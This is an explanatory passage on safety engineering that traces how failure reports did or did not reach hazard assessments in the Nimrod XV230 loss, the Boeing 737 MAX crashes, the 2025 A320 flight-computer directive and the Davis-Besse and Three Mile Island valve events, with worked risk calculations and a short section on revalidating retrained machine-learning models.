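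A separate standard, MIL-STD-882E, covers hazards. The US Defense Department's page *System Safety* explains that it applies from the start of a programme until the disposal of the equipment. Once the equipment is in service, the programme office must keep identifying hazards and maintaining its hazard tracking system. AcqNotes adds that this work must use data on mishaps and the system's health, and that the office and the users must tell each other about new hazards and changed risks.

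Failure reports are a source of data on a system's health, so FRACAS results should reach the people who track hazards. The handbook provides for this only in general terms. The passage that GlobalSpec quotes requires FRACAS staff to coordinate with system safety and several other disciplines to avoid duplicated effort and keep costs down. A programme could plausibly meet that requirement by holding a monthly meeting, without ever comparing failures with the hazard log.

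Britain operated the Nimrod under its own rules, which from September 2002 required a safety case for every military aircraft. But its arrangements had the same two parts, with the same gap between them.

### The duct and the fuel

Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, spent two years investigating the loss for the defence secretary and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Its executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, traces the accident to three design decisions made over 20 years.

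In about 1969, the original manufacturer fitted a cross-feed duct that carried hot air from one engine to another, so that the crew could shut engines down and restart them in flight. In about 1979, British Aerospace added a Supplementary Cooling Pack, which drew the same hot air through a further length of duct. In about 1989, British Aerospace made air-to-air refuelling a permanent feature. The duct reached around 400 degrees and ran through the bottom of a bay beside the No. 7 fuel tank, close to fuel pipes and couplings. Air-to-air refuelling created a new way for fuel to reach the duct.

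According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230*, the crew received fire and smoke warnings almost together, about 90 seconds after the aircraft had taken on 22,000 lb of fuel from a tanker. They began emergency drills at once and turned towards Kandahar. Six minutes after the first warning, the pilot of a nearby Harrier saw the Nimrod explode. The crew could not have put the fire out, because it was in a part of the fuselage that they could not reach and that had no automatic extinguishers.

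The RAF's Board of Inquiry could not visit the site because of the fighting, and most of the wreckage soon disappeared, so the Board worked from photographs, witnesses, the accident data recorder and a damaged tape. *The Nimrod Review* nevertheless treats it as certain that the fire started when fuel touched the duct, probably where it could get in between two types of insulation. The source of the fuel is less certain. Haddon-Cave thought an overflow during refuelling most likely, followed by a leaking coupling, and thought it much less likely that a failed duct had damaged a coupling. In the first two cases, the duct was working normally when it ignited the fuel.

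### Leaks that mechanics repaired

The RAF had good warning of the danger. FlightGlobal reported that flight tests of another version of the Nimrod had identified it in the mid-1980s. The RAF confirmed that it had done nothing at the time about the MR2, which was XV230's version, and called this "particularly disturbing".

Leaks also became more common, rising from 0.5 to 3.5 per thousand flying hours between 1980 and 2000, according to a brief from the Society of Petroleum Engineers (SPE). Because these are rates, more flying alone cannot explain the sevenfold increase. More diligent reporting might explain some of it. After the crash, the RAF told crews to report every leak, and Irwin Mitchell's *Nimrod Fuel Leaks* records more than 300 reports in about the next two years, which suggests that the earlier counts may have been incomplete. But either a real rise or a long history of missed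 leaks should have led someone to look for a pattern.

*Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of the Nimrod Review, criticises the lack of trend monitoring for leaks and the failure to analyse past duct failures. Much of the information needed for this already existed. According to a QinetiQ report quoted in *Nimrod Information*, a thread on a pilots' forum, a group that serviced the aircraft, NSG, had mapped the leaks found at successive overhauls, and the maps showed recurrent problems. Neither the manufacturer nor the ministry's project team seemed to know how detailed the maps were, and nobody had required NSG to send them.

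In *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, Haddon-Cave (2013) calls the attitude to leaks "the normalization of deviance", meaning that people had come to accept a fault as normal because it kept happening without a disaster. The attitude persisted after the crash. When the ministry confirmed 25 leaks in six months in 2006 and 2007, it told BBC News that they had not compromised safety and that normal maintenance had fixed them.

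### The burst duct on XV227

On 22 November 2004, a post-flight check found that part of the cooling pack's duct on XV227 had failed. The RAF station held an inquiry, which attributed the failure to corrosion and made seven recommendations. In June 2007, nine months after the loss of XV230, the defence minister Adam Ingram told Parliament the status of each recommendation. *Nimrod Information* (Da4orce, 2007) reproduces his answer.

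| Recommendation | Position in June 2007 |
|---|---|
| Replace the same duct across the fleet | Closed: new ducts fitted |
| Set a maximum service life for such ducts | Ongoing |
| Introduce a maintenance policy for them | Ongoing: the manufacturer's study about to appear |
| Check whether the leak warning system covers every duct | Closed: only the duct that burst lacked cover |
| Install a leak warning for that duct and the cross-feed ducts | Rejected: "an isolated incident", and too slow to fit before the aircraft retired |
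| Use the incident in training for air engineers | Closed: publicised at once |
| Correct the crew's reference cards | Closed: amended |

Most of this is respectable failure reporting. The inquiry found a cause, the RAF replaced the part on every aircraft, and someone tracked the recommendations. The minister also argued, fairly as far as corrosion is concerned, that new ducts should outlast the fleet because the old ones had gone 25 years without a fault.

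Replacing the ducts across the fleet made a burst duct less likely but did nothing about the fuel overflow or the leaking coupling, which Haddon-Cave considered the likelier causes of the XV230 fire. A new duct gets as hot as an old one, so fuel that drips on it can ignite just as easily. None of the seven recommendations was to reassess the fire hazard in the hazard log.

The statement that only one duct lacked cover is also doubtful. According to the inquiry report, as quoted by Tappers Dad in *Nimrod Information*, neither the ruptured duct nor the bomb bay section of the cross-feed duct had a leak warning system. The RAF's later review may have found that crews would have noticed a failure of the second duct in some other way, but the minister did not explain this.

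### Hazard H73

XV227's duct burst while the safety case was still under way. Pennington's *Normalisation of Deviance* reports that the work lasted from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000. BAE Systems, the successor to British Aerospace, carried out the first two phases, and the project team did the third. QinetiQ acted as independent adviser.

BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The two groups overlapped, and H73, the risk of fire from the hot-air duct, was in both. *The Nimrod Review* found that BAE Systems had deliberately not disclosed at the handover meetings how much work it had left unfinished, and that QinetiQ had signed off the work without reading any of the reports. The project team then dealt with the outstanding hazards itself and rated H73 "Tolerable".

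That rating depended on a low estimate of probability. The head of the project team told the inquest that an explosion in the bay had been graded "improbable", Army Technology reported. According to a BBC report copied in *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)*, another forum thread, the grading took place at a meeting in August 2004, three months before XV227's duct burst. The team still had four months after the burst to reconsider the grade before it finished the safety case.

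Haddon-Cave blames a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. But if no fire of this kind had occurred in 35 years, one could say with 95% confidence only that the fleet would suffer fewer than one every 12 years or so. The permanent refuelling equipment dated from about 1989, so by 2004 the aircraft had flown in that form for only about 15 years. Even without a fire, a record that short is compatible with one every five years. Neither rate is nearly low enough to call an accident that kills everyone on board "improbable".

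*The Nimrod Review* concludes that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss. This is probably right, though it is easy to be confident in hindsight. After the crash, according to FlightGlobal, the RAF stopped using the hot-air pipe to the cooling pack and limited the fuel that crews could take into one of the tanks. The RAF could be slow, and the study of duct maintenance was still unpublished two and a half years after XV227's duct burst. But these operating restrictions needed no redesign, so the project team could have imposed them well before September 2006 if it had rated H73 properly in early 2005.

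### Where the warnings stopped

The eight-step procedure from event to verified requirement shows how far each warning got.

| Warning | What people did | Where it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of another Nimrod version, mid-1980s | Identified the fire risk | Nobody turned it into a requirement for the MR2 |
| Rising rate of fuel leaks | Repaired the leaks and mapped some of them | Nobody looked for a common cause or sent the maps to those assessing hazards |
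| XV227's burst duct, 2004 | Found the cause and replaced the duct on every aircraft | Nobody compared the event with H73 |

The duct failure on XV227 came closest to prompting a change to the hazard log. Anyone who had compared the incident with the log would have found an entry that was either unfinished or relied on the word "improbable", and would have had to defend it just after an unexpected failure. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* describes a habit of treating such incidents as one-offs. Fuel leaks on Harriers and Tornados did not prompt questions about the Nimrod either, although some of the designs were similar.

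A failure database and a hazard log can both pass an audit even if nobody connects them. One reason they stay unconnected is that different people keep them. Mechanics at an RAF base knew about the leaks, while engineers at BAE Systems and in the project team assessed the hazards. No contract or procedure required the mechanics to tell the engineers about the leaks.

Coding failures by part also hides combinations. A leaking coupling belongs to the fuel system and a corroded duct to the hot-air system, so the two appear in separate lists, each with its own specialist. H73 required fuel and heat in the same bay, and an analyst would not see that combination from sorting either list by part number.

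A mechanic who stops a leak by replacing a seal is right to close the report. But the leak is also evidence of how often fuel escapes near a hot duct, and that evidence is just as relevant after the repair. With 3.5 leaks per thousand flying hours, the mechanics could have closed every report on time while the hazard grew.

It would help to make a small change to the form, requiring whoever closes a report to first enter the number of the hazard it bears on, or "none", and state whether the estimate in the log still holds. More than 300 leak reports in two years is about three a week, which one safety engineer could handle. The engineer should also check a sample of the "none" answers, because "none" will be the quickest answer to enter.

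Forms would not have solved everything, because the ministry was trying to cut its logistics costs by 20% in five years and, according to the *Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), managers' attention had gone to savings and reorganisation. A team that reviewed the Nimrod's airworthiness in 1998 had warned about the conflict between shrinking resources and growing demands, but its concerns were dismissed in the notes of a later meeting as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". The government accepted 80 of the Review's 84 recommendations and created an independent regulator for military aviation. Resources are still under pressure, however. In the Ministry of Defence's *Remembering Nimrod XV230*, published for the 20th anniversary in September 2026, a director of engineering acknowledges "significant resource challenges" and warns that they must not distract from safety.

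### How much a fix removes

Reliability engineers have a simple formula for predicting what a set of repairs will achieve. They divide failures into modes, each with its own rate, and judge what fraction of each mode a fix will prevent. That fraction is the fix effectiveness, d. A mode with rate λ keeps a rate of (1 − d) × λ after the fix, so:

new total rate = rate of modes with no fix + sum of (1 − d) × λ over the corrected modes

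Take an invented fleet with 3.5 fuel leaks per thousand flying hours:

| Cause of leak | Rate before | Fix effectiveness | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardened seals | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Loose couplings | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Other causes | 0.5 | No fix | 0.5 |
| Total | 3.5 | | 1.3 |

The values of d usually start as engineers' judgements, which can easily be too optimistic. If both fixes were only 50% effective, the new rate would be 2.0, and the engineers might need a lot of field data to notice, as with the allergy device.

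The formula counts failures, whatever their consequences. Suppose the leaks from other causes are the ones that occur beside the hot duct. The fleet then has 63% fewer leaks and exactly the same risk of fire. XV227 is a real case of this sort. Fitting new ducts may well have been close to 100% effective against ruptures for years, but its effectiveness against fuel falling on an intact duct was zero. (The simple formula also leaves out failure modes that have yet to appear. Fuller versions add an allowance for them.)

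### When the part is a retrained model

The formula assumes that fixing one failure mode does not affect the others. This is usually reasonable for aircraft parts, because a new seal does not alter the wiring. It is a poor assumption for a machine-learning model, because the same weights produce every output.

Suppose the maker of the allergy device tries to fix omissions by retraining its model, and expects this to be 90% effective. The figures below are invented and show errors per 100,000 summaries.

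| Error | Before | Formula's prediction | Found after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy left out | 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Wrong dose | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Discontinued drug listed as current | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 7 | 4.3 | 9.3 |

The fix did what the maker wanted, but the device became a third less reliable. Someone who tested only for missing allergies would close the report believing the problem was solved. A fix in ordinary code, such as copying the allergy list directly from the record, is closer to a new seal. It can have its own bugs, but it has no obvious way of changing the doses.

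*Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2023) explains why retraining can invalidate a safety case. Developers may be unable to predict how even a small change in the training data will affect a model, so under current practice they would have to repeat the whole assessment. The old model's field record also loses much of its value. After retraining, the maker of the allergy device cannot simply count the old version's millions of summaries as evidence for the new one, just as the RAF could not simply count the years before it changed how Nimrods refuelled.

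Picardi and colleagues want to make reassessment proportionate to the change. Developers would find the assumptions the safety case depends on and build monitors to detect when one stops being true. For a speech recogniser trained on adult voices, a monitor would detect children's voices. When a monitor goes off, people assess the effect on the safety case and write a change impact report. They may then retrain the model and redo only the affected parts of the case, or leave the model unchanged and restrict where the system operates.

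The proposal is conceptual, and its hardest step is deciding which parts of the case still hold after the model is retrained. It draws on transfer learning, in which developers retrain some layers of a neural network and keep the rest fixed. But changing the later layers can alter any output, even if the earlier layers stay fixed. Until there is better evidence, the developer should measure every known failure mode again after retraining and look for new ones.

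The monitors are valuable even when nobody retrains the model. In one of the paper's examples, an object classifier is right 87% of the time and meets a certain kind of object once every 10 hours of operation, so it makes about one error every 77 hours. If the system moves somewhere that such objects are twice as common, the interval falls to about 38 hours, even though the model and its accuracy are unchanged. A failure-reporting system that looks for broken parts would miss this change, but a monitor that counts encounters would show that the estimate in the hazard log was out of date.

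## The Boeing 737 MAX between its two crashes

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea shortly after take-off on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAX 8s, and the crashes killed 346 people. The warnings about the Nimrod never reached the people assessing its hazards, but news of the first MAX crash reached the right people within days. Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) soon knew which software had pushed the nose down. They let the aircraft keep flying while they warned pilots, began work on a fix and estimated how many more accidents to expect without one.

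### How reports change a design

Most reports in aviation concern events much smaller than a crash. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) makes some of these reports mandatory, provides a voluntary channel for others, and sets rules on confidentiality, analysis and follow-up. A second regulation lists the events that people must report, according to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance *How will Regulation (EU) No 376/2014 contribute to enhance aviation safety?* In the United States, NASA runs a confidential reporting scheme for pilots and other staff. Confidentiality matters because the person who knows most about a near miss often made a mistake during it.

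American rules also require manufacturers to tell the FAA about certain failures, malfunctions and defects. The FAA's *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook*, an undated draft that would replace the 2011 edition, illustrates this process with an invented case. A manufacturer reports smoke from a control unit for the passenger entertainment system. An FAA engineer looks for similar cases and finds eight more short circuits in the same part. In the reported case, the fault also burned through a container that should have stopped a fire from spreading, so the engineer then calculates the risk.

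A Corrective Action Review Board then decides what to do. If it finds the aircraft unsafe, the FAA can issue an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to owners and operators. A directive may require an inspection, a new part, different software or a change to the flight manual. The authority in the country responsible for the design leads for the worldwide fleet, so the FAA leads for Boeing and EASA for Airbus.

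### What Boeing assumed about MCAS

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was software that could lower the MAX's nose by moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. According to the Senate Commerce Committee, it activated only when pilots were flying manually with the flaps up and a sensor showed a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). The aircraft had two such sensors, but a false reading from one was enough to activate MCAS. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches, but MCAS would start again if the reading stayed high.

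Boeing rated an MCAS malfunction as "major", according to Satcom Guru's *Flawed Assumptions Pave Path to Disaster* (2019), a specialist blog article that draws on the final Lion Air crash report. This rating determined how reliable the sensor input had to be. The next category up, "hazardous", would have required a design that could survive the failure of one channel. By convention, a major failure may happen about once in 100,000 flight hours, a hazardous one once in 10 million, and a catastrophic one once in a billion.

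Boeing's hazard analysis relied on the assumption that pilots would respond to a false MCAS activation within four seconds. But in 2012 one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic", according to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*. The Committee also cites a 2016 dissertation that concluded pilots need 30 to 60 seconds to recover their full mental abilities after a startling event.

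Boeing had other chances to question the rating. In June 2016, an employee who reviewed designs on the FAA's behalf asked what would happen if the angle-of-attack reading was wrong. An engineer replied that MCAS would shut down immediately, which was untrue. Boeing also changed MCAS during flight testing without repeating its analysis of single and multiple failures, and its hazard assessment still described the earlier limits on how far MCAS could move the stabiliser.

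An alert meant to tell pilots when the two sensors disagreed did not work on more than 80% of the MAX fleet. The House Transportation Committee found that Boeing had known this since August 2017, when the MAX was already in service, but planned to fix it in 2020 and did not tell the FAA or its customers until after the Lion Air crash. The alert would not have stopped MCAS, but it was the only indication that directly indicated a problem with the sensors.

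### The November directive

On 6 November 2018, eight days after the crash, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin about false angle-of-attack readings. According to the bulletin, the stabiliser could move nose-down for up to ten seconds at a time and start again five seconds after the pilots released their trim switches. To stop this, they had to turn off the stabiliser's electric trim with two cutout switches, as the existing runaway-trim checklist required. The bulletin did not mention MCAS by name. It listed up to nine warnings and other effects that a false reading could cause, but it did not prepare crews for the confusion of facing many of them at once.

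The FAA issued an emergency directive the next day, acknowledging that one bad sensor could lead to repeated nose-down commands and "possible impact with terrain". But as FlightGlobal reported, the directive only required airlines to make pilots aware of the recovery procedure. This was a weak control, like the allergy device's on-screen reminder.

The FAA meant the directive to be temporary. FAA administrator Steve Dickson later wrote that the agency had already decided to require a design change when it issued the directive (House Transportation Committee, 2020). It expected Boeing to finish the new software by July 2019, so it had to judge whether a reminder to pilots would keep the risk low enough for about eight months.

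Meanwhile, Boeing reviewed its original safety work. On 17 December it told the FAA that it had not analysed false data from a single sensor, had considered repeated activations no worse than one, and had never updated the hazard assessment to match the final design. It concluded that none of this broke the rules, and a draft FAA review in early 2019 agreed. Both may have been right about the rules, but the hazard assessment was plainly incorrect, and a manufacturer needs to know that after a crash. In February, FAA officials were still describing the Lion Air crash to members of Congress as a "one-off".

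### How the FAA arrived at 15 accidents

On 3 December 2018, the FAA estimated the risk with TARAM, the method in the handbook. For a failure that happens at a constant rate, the formula is:

expected deaths = F × U × T × Σ × CP × FIR × EO

| Symbol | Meaning | In the MAX analysis |
|---|---|---|
| F | How often the triggering event occurs, per flight hour | A sensor wrongly reads high; rate worked out below |
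| U | Average use of each aircraft | About 3,000 hours a year (an assumption made here) |
| T | Time | 30 years |
| Σ | Number of aircraft | 4,800 |
| CP | Probability that the event leads to an accident | 1 in 100 |
| FIR | Deaths per person on board, including people on the ground | 1.05 |
| EO | People on board | 180 to 190, judging by the totals |

A design error that is present on every aircraft has no frequency of its own, so under the handbook, analysts set F to the frequency of something else in the chain of events. For MCAS, this was the sensor failure. An analyst who has seen no failures divides 0.693 by the hours flown, which gives the failure rate that would have a 50% chance of producing no failures in that time.

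The FAA estimated 15.4 accidents and 2,921 deaths over the fleet's lifetime with the November directive in force but no change to MCAS, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*. The House Transportation Committee gives that lifetime as 30 years, while Marco Eagle's *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) gives about 45. Both may be right if each aircraft flies for about 30 years and the last is built 15 years after the first. Either way, the FAA expected an accident every two or three years.

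If 1 activation in 100 ends in an accident, 15.4 accidents imply 1,540 activations. The fleet would fly 4,800 × 30 × 3,000 hours, or 432 million, so a false reading would trigger MCAS about once in 280,000 hours. That is rare enough for a "major" failure but about 36 times too frequent for a "hazardous" one. If the failure had been rated "hazardous", Boeing could not have let MCAS depend on one sensor.

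### Varying the share of crews who respond correctly

The FAA had a reasonable argument for not grounding the MAX at once, despite its estimate of 15 accidents. Dickson told CNBC that the agency made the estimate to help decide how quickly Boeing had to fix MCAS. Most of the projected accidents were far in the future, when thousands more aircraft would be flying, so the risk before July 2019 was much smaller.

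It can be estimated roughly. The fleet had about 240 aircraft at the time of the first crash and was growing by about 30 a month. At that rate, it would fly about 260 aircraft-years from early December to the end of July, compared with 144,000 over its whole life. The table keeps the implied rate of sensor failures fixed and changes only the share of crews who fail to respond correctly.

| Crews who fail | Accidents over the fleet's life | Chance of an accident by the end of July 2019 | Expected deaths by then | Risk to each person on board, per million flight hours |
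|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.5 | 0.3% | 0.5 | 0.004 |
| 1 in 100 (FAA) | 15.4 | 2.7% | 5 | 0.04 |
| 1 in 10 | 154 | 24% | 53 | 0.4 |
| 1 in 4 | 385 | 50% | 132 | 0.9 |
| 1 in 2 | 770 | 75% | 264 | 1.9 |

With the FAA's assumed rate of crew failure, the chance of a second crash before the fix was under 3%. Changing only that rate, to half of all crews, raises the chance to 75%.

The draft handbook gives guidelines for such decisions, though the FAA may depart from them. Expected deaths before a fix should not exceed three, or one if the aim is to prevent a second catastrophic accident. By this rough calculation, the MAX exceeded both limits even if only 1 crew in 100 failed. Under the handbook, the FAA should also consider urgent action when the risk to each person on board exceeds one in a million per flight hour. The MAX was far below that level if 1 crew in 100 failed, and would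 have exceeded it only if slightly more than 1 in 4 did. So the case for treating the problem as urgent depended heavily on how pilots would behave, which nobody had measured.

Polek (2019), in *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes*, reports that the FAA assumed 99 crews in 100 would react correctly within ten seconds, which Boeing's test pilot had failed to do. Robert Jones, a former FAA engineer, told The Columbian how he chose a similar figure for a different analysis. He asked several FAA pilots, got wildly different answers, and settled on 1 in 100 as a reasonable estimate. Such a rough estimate may be good enough for ranking minor problems, but the FAA's estimate for the MAX helped decide whether hundreds of aircraft kept flying.

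The FAA also had field data from two known activations, both on the Lion Air aircraft. On the flight before the crash, the crew had faced the same fault and landed safely with help from a third pilot in the cockpit. If only 1 crew in 100 failed to handle the fault, the chance of at least one crash in two activations would be about 2%.

The handbook recommends this kind of check, in which analysts apply their figures to past operation and compare the result with what happened. Assuming deliveries rose steadily after the MAX entered service in May 2017, the fleet had flown about half a million hours by the first crash. At the implied sensor rate, analysts would have expected 1.8 activations in that time, which fits the two that occurred. Under the crew assumption, they would have expected 0.02 crashes, but there had been one.

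This evidence has limits. The Lion Air pilots did not know that MCAS existed, and the FAA could reasonably expect crews to do better after the directive. The FAA also analyses many problems, usually after something has gone wrong, so a coincidence with a 2% probability will sometimes occur. But it had not measured how much the directive helped. The Ethiopian pilots used the cutout switches, but they could not move the stabiliser by hand and turned the electric trim back on. The FAA ran another TARAM analysis on 12 March 2019 and grounded the MAX the next day.

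A simulator trial in November 2018 could have tested the assumption. Twenty ordinary airline crews who had read the directive would probably have been enough to reveal a failure rate of 1 in 4, because at that rate the chance that all 20 succeed is only 0.3%. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 crew in 100 fail would have taken about 300 crews without a failure, which was impractical in the time available. Failures would have been especially informative, since pilots expect trouble in a simulator and would have tended to do better there than in flight. Boeing did run simulator tests before the MAX returned to service. They showed that pilots were not using the right procedures, according to a New York Times report quoted by the House Transportation Committee. In January 2020 Boeing recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots.

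### Criticism and reform

The MAX crashes prompted Congress to order an independent review of TARAM in December 2020. The National Academies' resulting *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) makes 13 recommendations. The reviewers worked without the details of the MAX analysis, a serious omission given the review's origin, because the FAA declined to discuss it with them.

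One of the National Academies' main criticisms is that a single best estimate can make an analysis look more certain than it is. They recommend comparing a range of estimates with the risk guideline. If the whole range is above the guideline, the FAA can confidently reject the risk, and if it is all below, the FAA can accept it. If the range straddles the guideline, the analysts do not yet know enough to decide. In December 2018, a fair range for crew failures might have been 1% to 50%, and the resulting range of risk to each person on board would have straddled the level for urgent action. The sensible response would have been to ground the aircraft or run the simulator trial, preferably both.

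The reviewers also asked the FAA to measure how pilots, mechanics and cabin crews perform in a wide range of conditions. They suggested that the FAA model its failure analysis on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's probabilistic methods, which the commission also uses to score precursors. They called for independent review of TARAM analyses, at least after significant incidents in flight. They found that the FAA had only one recognised expert in the method and no formal training course. Jones told The Columbian that former colleagues had told him the agency was setting up a group to improve its analyses.

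The FAA's draft handbook recommends a sensitivity study, in which analysts repeat the calculation with high and low values for variables such as human reliability. It also recommends recording their confidence in each input. But it warns against deliberately cautious estimates, since these can divert limited resources to problems that are not dangerous. That advice is fair when the FAA is deciding which of many small problems to fix first, but after a crash, an optimistic guess risks so much more harm that cautious values deserve more weight.

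Other reforms concern the assumptions manufacturers make before certification. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates accidents, made recommendations on how manufacturers predict whether pilots will recognise failures and how they will respond, including when several alerts sound together. FAA (2022) lists the safety issues in the MAX's original design, including MCAS's reliance on one sensor, its repeated commands and how far it could move the stabiliser. Boeing redesigned MCAS to use both sensors and not to activate repeatedly, so the outcome of a failure depends much less on how fast the pilots react.

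### The Airbus A320 in late 2025

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancun to Newark descended without a command from its pilots. Scramble's *EASA issues EAD for A320-family* (2025) reports that the descent lasted several seconds before the autopilot corrected it. Airbus reviewed the event and suspected one of the elevator aileron computers, which turn commands into movements of the control surfaces. Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in the computer, according to ch-aviation's *Airbus recalls around 6,000 A320s* (2025).

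On 28 November, 29 days after the event, EASA issued an emergency directive that prohibited the affected version of the computer, L104, and required airlines to install L103+. The FAA issued a matching directive the same day (FAA, 2026). About 6,000 aircraft were affected, and airlines had until 30 November to comply. On newer aircraft, the fix essentially reversed a recent software update and took at most a few hours, while older ones needed new hardware, according to ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* (2025).

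The first official response was faster for the MAX, with the FAA issuing its directive nine days after the Lion Air crash. But that directive told pilots how to cope with a dangerous function, while EASA's required the suspected cause to be removed from the aircraft.

It probably mattered most that Airbus could go back to software that had already flown, whereas Boeing had no earlier version of MCAS in service to restore. An official at Canada's aviation regulator argued in an email that MCAS "has to go", but removing it would not have been simple, because Boeing had included it partly to meet certification rules on how the aircraft handled. The maker of the allergy device could go back to an earlier version, as Airbus did, only if its supplier still offered the old language model.

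Airbus and EASA also had less reason to rely on pilots. EASA's *AD 2026-0134* (2026), a later directive on the same problem, gives the worst case as an elevator movement severe enough to exceed the aircraft's structural strength (the elevator is the control surface that pitches the nose up or down). A pilot could do little about that, so nobody could plausibly divide the risk by 100 to allow for a good crew.

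The A320 fix also disrupted flights for only a few days, whereas grounding the MAX in November 2018 would have kept a new and profitable aircraft out of service for months while Boeing rewrote the software. EASA and Airbus therefore faced a much easier choice, and their speed does not prove that they would have grounded the MAX. The memory of the two MAX crashes may also have made them more cautious, but the directives contain no evidence either way.

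They acted before they were sure of the cause. EASA's 2026 directive described the computer's malfunction as only a "possible contributing factor", based on Airbus's preliminary assessment. By contrast, when Congress asked Dickson why the FAA had not grounded the MAX in December 2018, he said the agency had not known the root cause of the crash. His later written answers show that the FAA knew about the faulty sensor and the part MCAS had played.

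As with the allergy device, field data will take a long time to show whether the fix worked, because only one event was known to begin with. Tests that deliberately corrupt the computer's data would be more informative. EASA has continued to revise its requirements, and its *PAD 26-050* (2026) proposed a further directive on the same computer.

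## Nuclear precursors: Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island

On 24 September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and operators cut back the emergency cooling while the reactor was losing water. They found the open valve in time to save the core. Eighteen months later, operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania made the same mistake after the same kind of failure, and about half the core melted. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) now estimates how close events like the one at Davis-Besse came to damaging a core. The calculation resembles the FAA's for the 737 MAX, but the NRC can do it before an accident happens.

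### Two stuck valves

Babcock & Wilcox supplied both reactors. High pressure kept their cooling water from boiling. A tank called the pressurizer, partly filled with steam, regulated the pressure, and a relief valve at the top opened if the pressure rose too far. Operators used the water level in this tank to judge how much water the whole system held.

At Davis-Besse, a false signal reduced the supply of water that carried heat away from the reactor. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), the relief valve opened nine times and then stuck open. The NRC reported at the time that pressure fell from 2,255 to 875 pounds per square inch in about 21 minutes. Emergency pumps started automatically, but the falling pressure let water boil elsewhere in the system, and the steam pushed water up into the pressurizer, so the level there rose even as the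 reactor lost coolant. Operators had learned never to let the pressurizer fill completely, so they cut back the pumps. After about 20 minutes they realised what was wrong and closed a second valve, the block valve, to stop the leak.

On 28 March 1979, Three Mile Island's second reactor lost its normal water supply and its relief valve stuck open, as had happened at Davis-Besse. A light on the control panel went out when the power that opened the valve went off, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had shut. When they saw the pressurizer level rise, they cut back the emergency pumps. Nobody closed the block valve for 2 hours and 22 minutes. The reactor had been running at 97% of full power, compared with 9% at Davis-Besse, so its fuel gave off far more heat after the shutdown. Derivan, who was the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse during the 1977 event, defends the operators in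 *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*.

One reason the lesson did not reach Three Mile Island is that official records described the Davis-Besse event as a valve failure. The NRC reported it under the heading "Valve malfunctions", and a later NRC entry gives the cause as a relay missing from the valve's control circuit. The missing relay explains why the valve stuck, but not why trained operators turned down the cooling. Installing the relay would fix Davis-Besse's valve but would not help a plant whose valve stuck for another reason. This had already happened at Three Mile Island. According to the NRC, the same reactor's relief valve stuck open on 29 March 1978, almost a year before the accident, after a fuse blew and a power-supply module failed.

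Some engineers at Babcock & Wilcox understood the danger. In November 1977, one proposed new instructions telling operators when they could safely cut back the pumps. In February 1978, another warned that the same event at higher power could have damaged the fuel. Colleagues worried that leaving the pumps on would overfill the system, and departments passed the question back and forth. The company still had not sent the new instructions to its customers when the Three Mile Island accident happened. An NRC inquiry concluded that the whole industry had to evaluate operating experience systematically.

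### Scoring an event

In 1978, a committee reviewing the first major study of reactor risk recommended that the NRC analyse precursors. According to *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004), the Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) programme began in the summer of 1979.

If an event disrupts the plant, for instance by shutting down the reactor, analysts calculate its conditional core damage probability (CCDP), the probability that the core would have been damaged given what went wrong. They treat the failures that occurred as certain and give equipment that worked, such as a pump that started, its usual chance of failing.

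The event tree below shows what can happen after a relief valve sticks open. All its probabilities are invented. Operators fail to close the block valve 1 time in 10. If they fail, emergency injection stops too early 1 time in 100. If injection continues, the plant must eventually reuse water that has collected in the bottom of the building, and this fails 1 time in 500.

| Block valve closed? | Injection continues? | Water reused? | Probability | Core |
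|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | – | – | 0.9 | Safe |
| No | Yes | Yes | 0.1 × 0.99 × 0.998 = 0.0988 | Safe |
| No | Yes | No | 0.1 × 0.99 × 0.002 = 0.0002 | Damaged |
| No | No | – | 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 | Damaged |

The CCDP is the sum of the last two rows, 0.0012, or about 1 in 800. The NRC puts the CCDP of the real Davis-Besse event at 1 in 1,000.

When equipment is out of order but nothing disrupts the plant, analysts calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. If a failed backup generator raises the risk of core damage from 1 in 100,000 to 5 in 100,000 per year, and nobody notices for three months, the increase is 4 in 100,000 per year × 0.25 years, or 1 in 100,000.

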